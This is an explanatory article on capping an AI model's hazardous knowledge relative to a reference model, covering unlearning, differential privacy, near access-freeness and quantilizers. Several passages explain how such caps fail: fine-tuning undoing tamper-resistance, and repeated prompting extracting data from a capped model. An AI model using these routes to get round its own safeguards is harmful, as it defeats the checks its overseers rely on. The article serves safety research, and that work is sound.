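# Capping an AI model's knowledge relative to a reference model

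## What it means to cap a model relative to another

Under a relative cap, an AI model may know, say or enable no more than a chosen reference, possibly plus a fixed allowance. The reference can be another model or a state of the world, such as the world before modern AI. An absolute cap has no reference and instead sets, for example, a maximum score or level of risk. Researchers and AI companies have applied relative caps to private data, copyrighted work and hazardous knowledge, meaning information or skill that would help someone cause severe harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

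Suppose a regulator wants to limit what AI models know about hazardous biology and tests them with four-option multiple-choice questions. An absolute rule would require every model to score at chance, which is 25%. A relative rule would require a model to score no higher than one trained without that biology. The two rules differ in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and four on text without documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). On 868 questions from the public WMDP-Bio test, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. The filtered models had seen almost none of the material, but they would still break the absolute rule by at least nine points.

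The filtered models probably score above chance partly because they are good at multiple-choice tests. On the full version of WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, and they also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, about chance, and the unfiltered model scored 36%. So the same filtered models fail the absolute rule when they see the options together and roughly pass it when they don't. The comparison with the unfiltered model is steadier, since that model leads by six to nine points in the first format and by ten to twelve in the second.

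### How a model comes to know something

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It processes a text in small pieces called tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities given to the tokens it contains. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris", and saying that the model knows the capital of France is shorthand for this. The test format without visible options uses the same idea. The experimenter computes the probability the model gives each of the four answers, corrects for their length, and marks the question right if the true answer scores highest.

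The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training, the process that adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and acquires its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples to improve the model in one domain or shape its behaviour.

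A model doesn't store each fact in a separate place in its weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a developer cannot find one document's contribution and delete it like a row in a database. The sure way to remove the document's influence is to train a new model without it, but developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These difficulties have led to interest in unlearning, which changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data.

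What a cap must cover also depends on how the model is released. Users reach a closed model through an interface that the developer can filter and monitor. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and run it without monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing techniques for making safeguards tamper-resistant. A cap on an open-weight model therefore has to hold for modified copies as well as the released version. A fair comparison would put the reference model through the same fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as uncover what a model already knew.

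### What the cap applies to

A relative cap can apply to what a model has learned, to what it outputs, or to what people achieve with it.

The usual reference for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Training involves chance, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models. Under the standard definition, as given in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), an unlearning method succeeds if the distribution of models it produces is within a set distance of the distribution from retraining. One popular way to measure that distance comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a computation's output hardly depends on any one person's data.

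This definition is stricter than a cap in that a model also fails if it knows too little. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question about F can score near zero on a test of forgetting and still be far from the retrained model, which would have answered some of those questions partly right. A safety cap sets only an upper limit on knowledge. But a developer who pushes a model far below the reference sacrifices usefulness unnecessarily, and a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

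A retrained model can answer correctly about data it never saw if it learned the same things from similar data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this by removing two circles and a star from a training set that holds many other circles and few other stars. The retrained model still recognises the removed circles, because it learned about circles from the rest, but gets the star wrong. Similarly, a model retrained without a handful of virology papers would still learn about virology from the remaining data. Capping knowledge of a whole subject therefore requires a reference model that never saw any example of it, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example.

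A cap on outputs compares the texts a model produces, or the probabilities it gives them, with those of the reference. Capping what a model learns does not guarantee a cap on its outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number deleted from the training data, which a model may still produce if it has learned what phone numbers look like. Conversely, a filter can block an output while the weights still encode the information behind it.

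What people achieve with a model's text is further removed from its knowledge, because it also depends on how they use the text. It is measured by uplift, a relative measure of how much better people do at a task with the model than with the comparison tools alone.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how the three differ. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract into the prompt. The filtered models answered well even though they had not learned the material, so they would have met a cap on learning but could have exceeded a cap on outputs. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can give a model a search tool can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little uplift, but they did not test this in a trial with people.

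### What the model may be compared with

Retrained models are in theory the cleanest reference, but they are also the most expensive to produce. A developer can instead use a cheaper reference, such as a smaller model or one trained on more carefully chosen data, and trust it because it is less capable or was trained on less. Such a model differs from the capped one in more than its hazardous knowledge, so a gap between their scores may partly reflect size or general skill.

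Other references already exist and need no special training. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. When the reference is a state of the world, the comparison depends heavily on the date chosen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

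This choice alone can determine whether a model passes. In the invented example below, a new model scores 48% on a test of hazardous biology, and the relative rule allows it to score at most two percentage points above the reference model.

| Compared with | Reference score | Highest score allowed | The new model (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (absolute cap at chance) | none | 25% | fails |
| A smaller model | 33% | 35% | fails |
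| A retrained model, without the hazardous biology | 36% | 38% | fails |
| A non-expert with the search tools of 2021 (pre-AI baseline) | 43% | 45% | fails |
| The developer's previous model | 47% | 49% | passes |
| A competitor's model | 52% | 54% | passes |
| The riskiest model already available (post-AI baseline) | 58% | 60% | passes |

Every row uses the same model and test. A developer who picks the reference after seeing the score can nearly always find one that lets the model pass.

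### Why compare at all

Older industries often manage risk with absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Such limits draw on decades of flights and failures, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Williams and colleagues explain that these outcomes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability, but a difference between two systems can still be informative when both totals are unknown. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when an AI system replaces an existing process, the true outcomes are often delayed, costly to establish or unknowable, but the system can be compared with that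 process without them. European transport regulation has long had a relative rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

There is also a practical argument against forbidding capabilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere. Withholding them from one more model deprives honest users of something while barely hindering attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open-weight releases. It puts the added risk of replicating available capabilities at close to zero, but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is available. The risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline is usually called marginal risk.

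The argument assumes that attackers know which available model is the riskiest, that they can switch to it easily, and that two risky models used together are no worse than one. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two always hold and think the third is unlikely. The argument also requires a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of each scenario without language models and then what the models add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios, where the AI system itself is the source of danger, have no such baseline. Even with a baseline, a percentage increase can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The allowance in a relative cap should therefore be an amount of harm or score, never a percentage of the reference model's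 level.

The main worry is that a relative cap is only as safe as its reference. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues by analogy that a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. One reader disputed the post's rough arithmetic with an example that, if anything, strengthens its case. In the example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with only two. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, so a cap that allows three points of added risk would let that developer proceed.

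That objection is strongest where the reference depends on what other developers do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as internet search but rejects comparison with every model already available, because models without sufficient safeguards are in wide circulation. The objection applies less to a retrained reference model, since a competitor's recklessness doesn't raise its score. But if the remaining data is enough to teach the dangerous skill, the retrained model has the skill too, and another model can match it exactly and still be dangerous.

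Much therefore depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is a retrained model, someone must decide what to leave out of its training data, and that choice can be arbitrary. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman must still decide what to do about photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Hazardous biology is also hard to delimit, since the boundary lies somewhere between a virology textbook and a weapons protocol. Outsiders also need a way to audit the reference and the comparison. A company may know little about a competitor's safeguards, and testing the new model carelessly or the reference generously will make the gap look smaller than it is. The reference can also shift over time, because a model that passes against its predecessor becomes the reference for the next release.

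## What differential privacy promises, and how far the analogy holds

Statisticians had to choose a reference for privacy long before AI developers had to choose one for safety. A census office wants to publish useful figures about a population without exposing anyone in it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard. As *A Bayesian Approach to Data Disclosure* restates his definition, a release discloses something if it lets anyone determine a value about a known individual more accurately than they could without it. An office that met this standard could publish only figures that reveal nothing new about any particular person.

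One strict standard of privacy is that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. *Differential Privacy*, a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, includes a proof, found with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this standard. The paper then offers a weaker standard that useful databases can meet. Researchers later copied the weaker standard to define unlearning, so its strengths and gaps matter for anyone who wants to cap hazardous knowledge in the same way.

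### Why a useful database always reveals something

Dwork's example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark alone reveals little about her height. But if the published Lithuanian average is 66 inches, the attacker can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. Dalenius's standard counts this as a disclosure, and it would happen whether or not Gross's record was in the database.

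Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that blurring the published figures doesn't prevent such accidents as long as the figures stay useful. They assume that the figures tell users something they could not have guessed, and that the figures alone don't reveal the secret. They then construct outside information that is useless by itself but reveals the secret to anyone who also has the figures.

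For example, suppose the published answers to four yes-or-no questions are 0110 and the secret is 1011. Someone who knows both compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and gets 1101. To a person who cannot predict the answers, 1101 is random noise, since every possible secret fits it equally well. A person who has read the answers can compare 1101 with 0110 in the same way and recover 1011. Real answers are not perfectly random and may contain noise, so the full proof also needs a method for extracting evenly random digits from answers that are only hard to guess, and error-correcting codes to recover the same digits from a noisy copy.

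Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived". Whoever prepares the outside information must already know the secret. But the proof does show that no publishing method can rule out disclosure in general if what it publishes is useful. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public database gives honest users and attackers the same answers. A company whose model answers biology questions is in a similar position when it cannot tell a student from an attacker.

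### The guarantee for a single record

Dwork describes the new standard as a change from absolute guarantees about disclosure to relative ones. Strictly speaking, Dalenius's standard was already relative, since it made a comparison with a world in which nobody has access to the database, but it was impossible to meet. Differential privacy is achievable because it uses a much closer reference, a world in which people use the database but one person's record is missing.

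The definition concerns a procedure K that takes a data set and produces an output with some element of chance. The output could be a table of averages or a trained model. K is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(K(D₂) ∈ S).

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the database and would have a 10% chance of refusing Gross cover if Gross's record were missing. Including the record can raise that probability to at most about 11.05%. The bound also applies in reverse, so the probability cannot fall below about 9.05%. If ε were zero, adding or removing a record could not change the probability of any result. Since changing one record at a time can turn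 any data set into any other, the output could not depend on the data at all, and the database would be useless.

The randomness usually comes from added noise. Dwork adds noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the true answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, and for ε = 0.1 the noise then has an average size of 10. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 smokers in a study developed cancer. The published count might be 3,991 or 4,012, which wouldn't change the medical conclusion. If someone instead asks whether one named smoker developed cancer, the true answer is 0 or 1, and noise of that size hides it.

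Gross's height still gets out under this guarantee, because the Lithuanian average is almost the same with or without Gross's record. The guarantee is only that a person's own record will not cause the harm. The blog post *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) traces the word "differential" to this focus on the difference that participation makes. Dwork (2011) gives the example of a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen even if Mary had stayed out of the study. Mary also benefits from the finding, because it leads her to join a programme to quit.

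### Unlearning as the same comparison

The definition of unlearning applies this comparison to a record that a model has already been trained on. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers. UK Biobank was telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and their data could no longer be used. Ginart and colleagues call a deletion exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the record. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) uses the same definition for a whole set of records.

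Retraining always satisfies this definition, so the difficulty is cost. Ginart and colleagues found cheaper exact methods for k-means clustering, a simple way of sorting data points into groups, and handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average across six data sets. For most other models, researchers settle for a close match. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, state the requirement in the form of differential privacy. If A is the training procedure, D the data, x the record to remove and M the removal procedure, then for every set T of possible models

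e^−ε ≤ Pr(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / Pr(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator describes the unlearned model and the denominator describes the retrained model. The bound covers every set of models, so it also covers whatever people later do with the model, which would be very valuable for open-weight models. If some prompt or fine-tuning brings out a fact from the unlearned model, the same treatment would bring it out of the retrained model almost as often.

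A model can have nearly the same weights as one retrained without a particular example and still reveal that it was trained on that example. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a certain example was in the training data. A removal procedure might shrink that weight from 5 to 0.001, very close to the zero that retraining would give, but someone could still tell from the nonzero weight that the example had been there. They therefore add randomness during training to hide such traces.

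A model trained with differential privacy meets the definition of forgetting with no further work, because no single record had much influence on it. But a model can also meet the definition without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels each new case by looking up the closest one. It isn't private at all, but deleting an example makes it forget that example exactly.

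*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to any set of up to m records, with a single ε for the whole set. It also examines how many records a developer can delete before the model gets noticeably worse on new data. For a model with d parameters trained on n records, methods based on differential privacy can handle roughly n/√d deletions, while a method that uses the identity of the deleted records can handle roughly n/d^¼. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, that works out to 10,000 and 100,000 deletions respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

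The better method has to store statistics about the training data, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that storing such information can itself lead to privacy breaches. A bigger limitation for AI safety is that Sekhari and colleagues' results assume convex losses, where any low point of the training error is also the lowest. Large language models don't satisfy that assumption, so although the definition still makes sense for them, these theorems don't supply a method that meets it.

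Even perfect retraining can leak a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, show this with a model that is just the sum of the numbers in a database. The database is either {−2, −1, 2} (sum −1) or {−2, 1, 2} (sum 1). People see the sum, and if it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to be deleted. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. Retraining on the remaining data gives 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An outsider who sees only that final sum, and knows how people react, can tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

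Chourasia and Shah propose comparing the unlearned model with any output that is independent of the deleted record, whether or not retraining would produce it. A fixed, untrained model satisfies their definition because it contains no trace of the record, even though it is useless. The same model fails the retraining definition because it is nothing like a retrained one. For safety, their definition is closer to what a cap requires, because a model's ignorance of hazardous biology poses no danger.

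### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The height example applies well to hazardous knowledge. A model trained without documents about a dangerous pathogen still learns general biology, which corresponds to the Lithuanian average. The model can infer the missing piece, or a user can supply it, as the remark about Gross did. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, answered well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A rule that a model must never help anyone reach a hazardous conclusion would probably fail for the same reason as Dalenius's standard, since a model that is useful to biologists will also complete some dangerous inferences. A relative cap makes the weaker promise that, although a dangerous answer may still appear, the developer's decision to train on the hazardous documents should not be what made it likely.

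Dwork and Naor proved their theorem for statistical databases, so applying it to AI models is an argument by analogy. Their contrived attacker is not a great worry here, because anyone who can encode a weapons protocol so that a model's answers decode it already has the protocol. The greater worry is an ordinary attacker who knows part of the method and can get the rest from the model.

The analogy fails because what needs protecting is different. Differential privacy hides Mary's data while allowing the finding about smoking to be published. With a pathogen, the hazard is the finding in a virologist's paper, not the paper's presence in the training data, and the finding is true regardless of whose paper the model was trained on. A model could satisfy differential privacy with a very small ε and still reveal the finding to anyone who asks, if enough documents contain it.

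The number of documents is a separate problem, because differential privacy protects one record at a time. Dwork shows that for a group of c records the permitted factor grows to e^(εc). With ε = 0.1, the factor grows with c as follows.

| Documents containing the knowledge | Permitted factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | about 22,000 |
| 1,000 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |

With 100 documents, an answer that the reference model gives once in 22,000 attempts could become nearly certain. With 1,000 documents, the bound allows an answer to become e^100 times as likely, which is no protection. These are upper limits, and the documents' real effect may be much smaller. But Dwork and Naor expect the bounds to "disintegrate" as groups grow, because the method is meant to publish facts about large groups. Private training tries to preserve knowledge that many documents share.

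In a real language model, the unit of protection can be a short stretch of text. Sinha and McKenna's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. The product description, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, gives an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence and a δ of about one in nine billion, which is roughly the probability that the bound fails. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens, according to *Google researchers released VaultGemma, an open weights model redacting personal information*. A scientific paper of 10,000 tokens would fill about ten sequences, for which the permitted factor is e^20, or about 485 million. The formal guarantee is therefore weak for one long paper and weaker still for a field of research.

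A developer could choose a much smaller ε. Keeping the factor at 1.105 for any 1,000 documents would take an ε of 0.0001 for each one, and the noise on a simple count would then have an average size of 10,000. The same limit would apply to every group of 1,000 documents, so the model would also struggle to learn any harmless subject that only 1,000 documents cover. As Chourasia and Shah put it, differential privacy "caps the information content of all records equally". Guo and colleagues report that most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large, and Sinha and McKenna note that the noise makes training less stable.

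### What a definition for topics would need

The growth of e^(εc) is a problem for differential privacy but not for every definition of unlearning. Under the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, a developer can name all 1,000 hazardous documents as the set to forget and require a factor of 1.105 for the whole set, while harmless documents need no such limit. However, the definition provides no way to decide which documents belong in the set.

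When a person withdraws their data, it is clear which record to delete. A topic has no owner who can identify its documents, and the retrained model can still learn the topic from any that the developer misses. A definition for topics would need a rule for which documents count, including those from which the hazardous facts follow even if no single document states them. A developer could keep removing documents until a model trained on the rest fails a test of the topic. That would place an absolute cap on the reference model's knowledge of the topic, and it might remove a lot of ordinary biology before the model fails the test.

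The definition should also penalise only excess knowledge. Ginart and colleagues suggest a one-sided version of approximate deletion, which limits how much more likely any set of models may be after deletion than after retraining. But like the standard definition, this would still reject a model that refuses every question about the topic. A safety definition could instead compare answers. For every prompt q in a stated class and every set H of hazardous answers, it might require

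Pr(model's answer to q ∈ H) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reference model's answer to q ∈ H) + δ.

Any model with less knowledge than the reference passes this test, even an untrained one, so the definition needs a separate requirement that the model stay useful on everything else. Chourasia and Shah include such a requirement for deletion: the model must be as useful as one retrained under equal privacy constraints. Near access-freeness likewise compares outputs, limiting in bits how far a model's outputs may depart from those of a model trained without the protected data. Unlearning benchmarks compare test scores.

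The allowances ε and δ must be set carefully because attackers can try repeatedly. If δ were 1%, the model could give a hazardous answer once in 100 attempts even if the reference never gave one. The factor e^ε also compounds over a conversation. A limit of ε = 0.1 on each of 100 answers permits a factor of e^10, about 22,000, for the whole conversation. The limit would therefore have to apply to whole conversations, or to everything one user can extract.

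Comparing answers also gives up the main advantage of comparing models. Guo and colleagues' bound covers every later prompt and every round of fine-tuning, whereas a bound on answers covers only the prompts and model version it names. For an open-weight release, the definition would therefore have to include fine-tuned copies and specify how much fine-tuning an attacker could do.

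## Theorems that bound a model's outputs by a safe model's

A cap on a model's answers needs a measure, called a divergence, of how far they are from the reference model's. Two divergences matter for relative caps. Suppose a model can respond to a question about a pathogen in three ways, and the reference model was trained without the hazardous papers.

| Answer | Reference model | Capped model | Ratio | Ratio as a power of 2 |
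|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| General background | 49% | 42% | 0.86 | −0.22 |
| Hazardous detail | 1% | 8% | 8 | 3 |

The maximum divergence is the largest number in the last column, 3 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is an average of that column, weighted by how often the capped model gives each answer. Here it is 0.50 × 0 + 0.42 × (−0.22) + 0.08 × 3, or about 0.15 bits. In general, for a model p and a reference q,

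D_max(p‖q) = the maximum over outputs y of log₂(p(y)/q(y))

D_KL(p‖q) = the sum over outputs y of p(y) × log₂(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence is small even though the hazardous answer has become eight times as likely, because the capped model still rarely gives that answer. A safety cap mostly concerns rare answers, so the maximum divergence suits it better. But both measures also count differences that add no hazard. For example, a model that always refused would have a maximum divergence of 1 bit from this reference, because it would refuse twice as often.

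### Near access-freeness

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from copyright. To win an infringement case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition around these two conditions. For each protected work C, the developer names a safe model, which is a reference model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

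D(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

where D is one of the two divergences.

With the maximum divergence, a useful bound follows in two steps. By definition, no single output y can be more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model. Now take any set E of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to C, and add up the probabilities of its members. The factor is the same for each of them, so

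p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x).

The bound is weaker with the KL divergence. It requires the logarithm of the ratio to stay close to its average for most outputs, and it adds the probability that the logarithm does not stay close.

The bound gives more protection against outputs that the safe model is less likely to produce. With k = 10, the capped model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce a given output. If the safe model would reproduce a page of a novel by chance with probability 2^−100, the capped model does so with probability at most 2^−90, which is too small to happen in practice. But if the safe model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, the bound is 10.24, and since no probability exceeds 1, the capped model could give that answer every time and still satisfy the bound.

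Ten bits are also exactly enough to pick one right answer out of 1,024. Suppose a dangerous procedure works at only one of 1,024 settings that look equally plausible. The safe model has to guess and is right once in 1,024 attempts on average, while a model within 10 bits of it can be right every time. A budget that protects a novel very well may therefore still let the model reveal the one fact an attacker lacks.

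### Building a capped model from two halves of the data

Training a separate safe model for each protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the training data in half so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, one of the two models never saw it and can serve as its safe model. The capped model then gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1:

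p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs y, of the smaller of q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x), and it is close to 1 when the two models assign similar probabilities to outputs for the prompt x. Since p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z(x) and at most q₂(y|x)/Z(x), the capped model's log-probability for any output is at most log₂(1/Z(x)) bits higher than either model's.

For example, suppose one model recites a certain poem half the time, the other recites a certain song half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Neither would produce the other's text by chance, so the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for both the poem and the song, and the capped model recites neither. Z is one half, and the cap is 1 bit.

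Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that starts from a model trained on all the data. The method generates an output from this full model, then discards it and tries again if the full model gave it more than 2^k times the probability that either half-model did. They tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with many copies of two extra images added. With a threshold of k = 500 bits, the method discarded 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the capped model copied either added image.

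Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce one particular picture with a probability of around 2^−7,680, so a bound of 2^500 times that probability still keeps the chance of an exact copy below 2^−7,000. The same threshold would be useless for hazardous text. Their larger language models had an average uncertainty of about 3.2 bits per token, and at that rate a 500-bit threshold would allow a model to output more than 150 tokens of instructions with certainty.

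They applied the two-halves method to language one token at a time. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either half-model, and the cap averaged about 0.23 bits per token, or 7% of the uncertainty. Under some rough assumptions, the probability of copying a passage then falls exponentially with its length, because the passage becomes improbable much faster than the total allowance grows. But the allowance still reaches about 230 bits over an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a hazardous answer may depend on only a handful of those tokens.

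Discarding outputs is slow for image generators, which take many steps to produce each image. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by blending a public model with information from private images at every step, and proves that the result is near access-free.

The two-halves method removes only what one half-model has learned and the other hasn't. If a hazardous fact appears in both halves of the data, both models give it a high probability, and so does the capped model. Vyas and colleagues handle works that appear in up to m items by splitting the data into m + 1 parts, but a fact found in 1,000 papers would require 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. A developer who could identify all 1,000 papers could put them in the same half instead, but could also leave them out of training.

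### Why a copyright guarantee differs from a privacy guarantee

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, with k in place of ε, but Vyas and colleagues explain that the two have different aims. Leaking even a few bits about a person, such as a diagnosis, can seriously violate their privacy, however the model words it. Copyright covers only sufficiently long pieces of original expression, never the ideas behind them, so leaking a few bits of a work is unlikely to infringe it. Their definition therefore explicitly lets a model use the ideas in protected works.

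Hazardous knowledge is more like the diagnosis, since a paraphrase of a weapons protocol is as dangerous as the original.

The definition also applies only to outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still meet the definition, as long as it never reproduced the protected works. The guarantee is therefore nearly worthless for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

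Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness limits only increases in probability, not decreases, which suits a safety cap. Vyas and colleagues can therefore suppress a memorised text completely, without adding noise to training.

The comparison also gives sensible results when users supply the protected text themselves. If a prompt contains a poem and an instruction to print it, the safe model prints it too, so the capped model complies. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy. A similar rule for hazardous knowledge would allow a model to repeat a protocol that the user already had.

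### Quantilizers

The same inequality can limit an AI system's actions. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action may take one that its designers never considered and would hate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

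Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q and reduces the others to zero. So for every action a,

P(a) ≤ base(a) / q.

This is the bound for near access-freeness with 2^k = 1/q, and choosing from the top 1/1,024 corresponds to k = 10. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

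expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If people doing a job cause $1,000 of unforeseen damage on average, a quantilizer that picks from their top 10% of actions causes at most $10,000 on average, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most $100,000. The designers don't need to know what the damage would be. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee on damage achieves a higher expected utility.

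The guarantee has the same weakness as before. If one human action in 1,000 would be disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a disastrous action at most 1% of the time. With q = 0.001, the bound reaches 100%, so every action in the top fraction could be disastrous.

Repetition makes this much worse, because ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, allow a factor of 10^10 for the whole sequence. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. How well quantilizing works also depends on how the score is wrong. University of Cambridge's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a reading-group notice, summarises a paper by Ryan Carey on this question. Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the human demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates performance,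 but plain imitation or plain optimisation does better if the score underestimates performance.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

The event bound is correct, but it doesn't prevent copying. Aloni Cohen proves this in two ways in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026).

In the first proof, a user gets a protected text word for word by describing only its ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. Cohen imagines a training method that also builds an index from each work's ideas to its text. When a prompt matches an entry in the index, the model returns that text, and otherwise it works like an ordinary language model. Suppose the two-halves method is used with this training method, and a user describes the ideas of a poem that appears in only one half of the data. The half-model trained on the poem gives it a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of zero. The other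 half-model gives the poem a tiny probability, say 2^−300. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore 2^−300 for the poem and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the capped model outputs the poem every time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, which allows a different k for each prompt. Z is 2^−300 on this prompt, so k is 300 bits, and the bound is 2^300 × 2^−300 = 1. The construction gives the least protection on prompts where the two half-models disagree most, which may be the prompts on which one of them has memorised something. A developer could make the model refuse whenever Z is too small, but this would also block harmless questions that only one half-model can answer.

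The second proof applies even when one small k holds for every prompt. If the safe model only flips coins and k = 10, a capped model could respond to prompt number 1 with the first 10 bits of its training data, to prompt 2 with the next 10 bits, and so on. The coin-flipping model would produce any given 10 bits with probability 1/1,024, so every response exactly meets the bound. A user who sends 100,000 of these prompts would get a million bits of the training data.

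A much smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct value of each bit about 53.6% of the time. Someone who asks for the same bit roughly 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Limiting each response therefore doesn't limit what a user can extract by asking repeatedly, or what several users can extract by pooling their answers.

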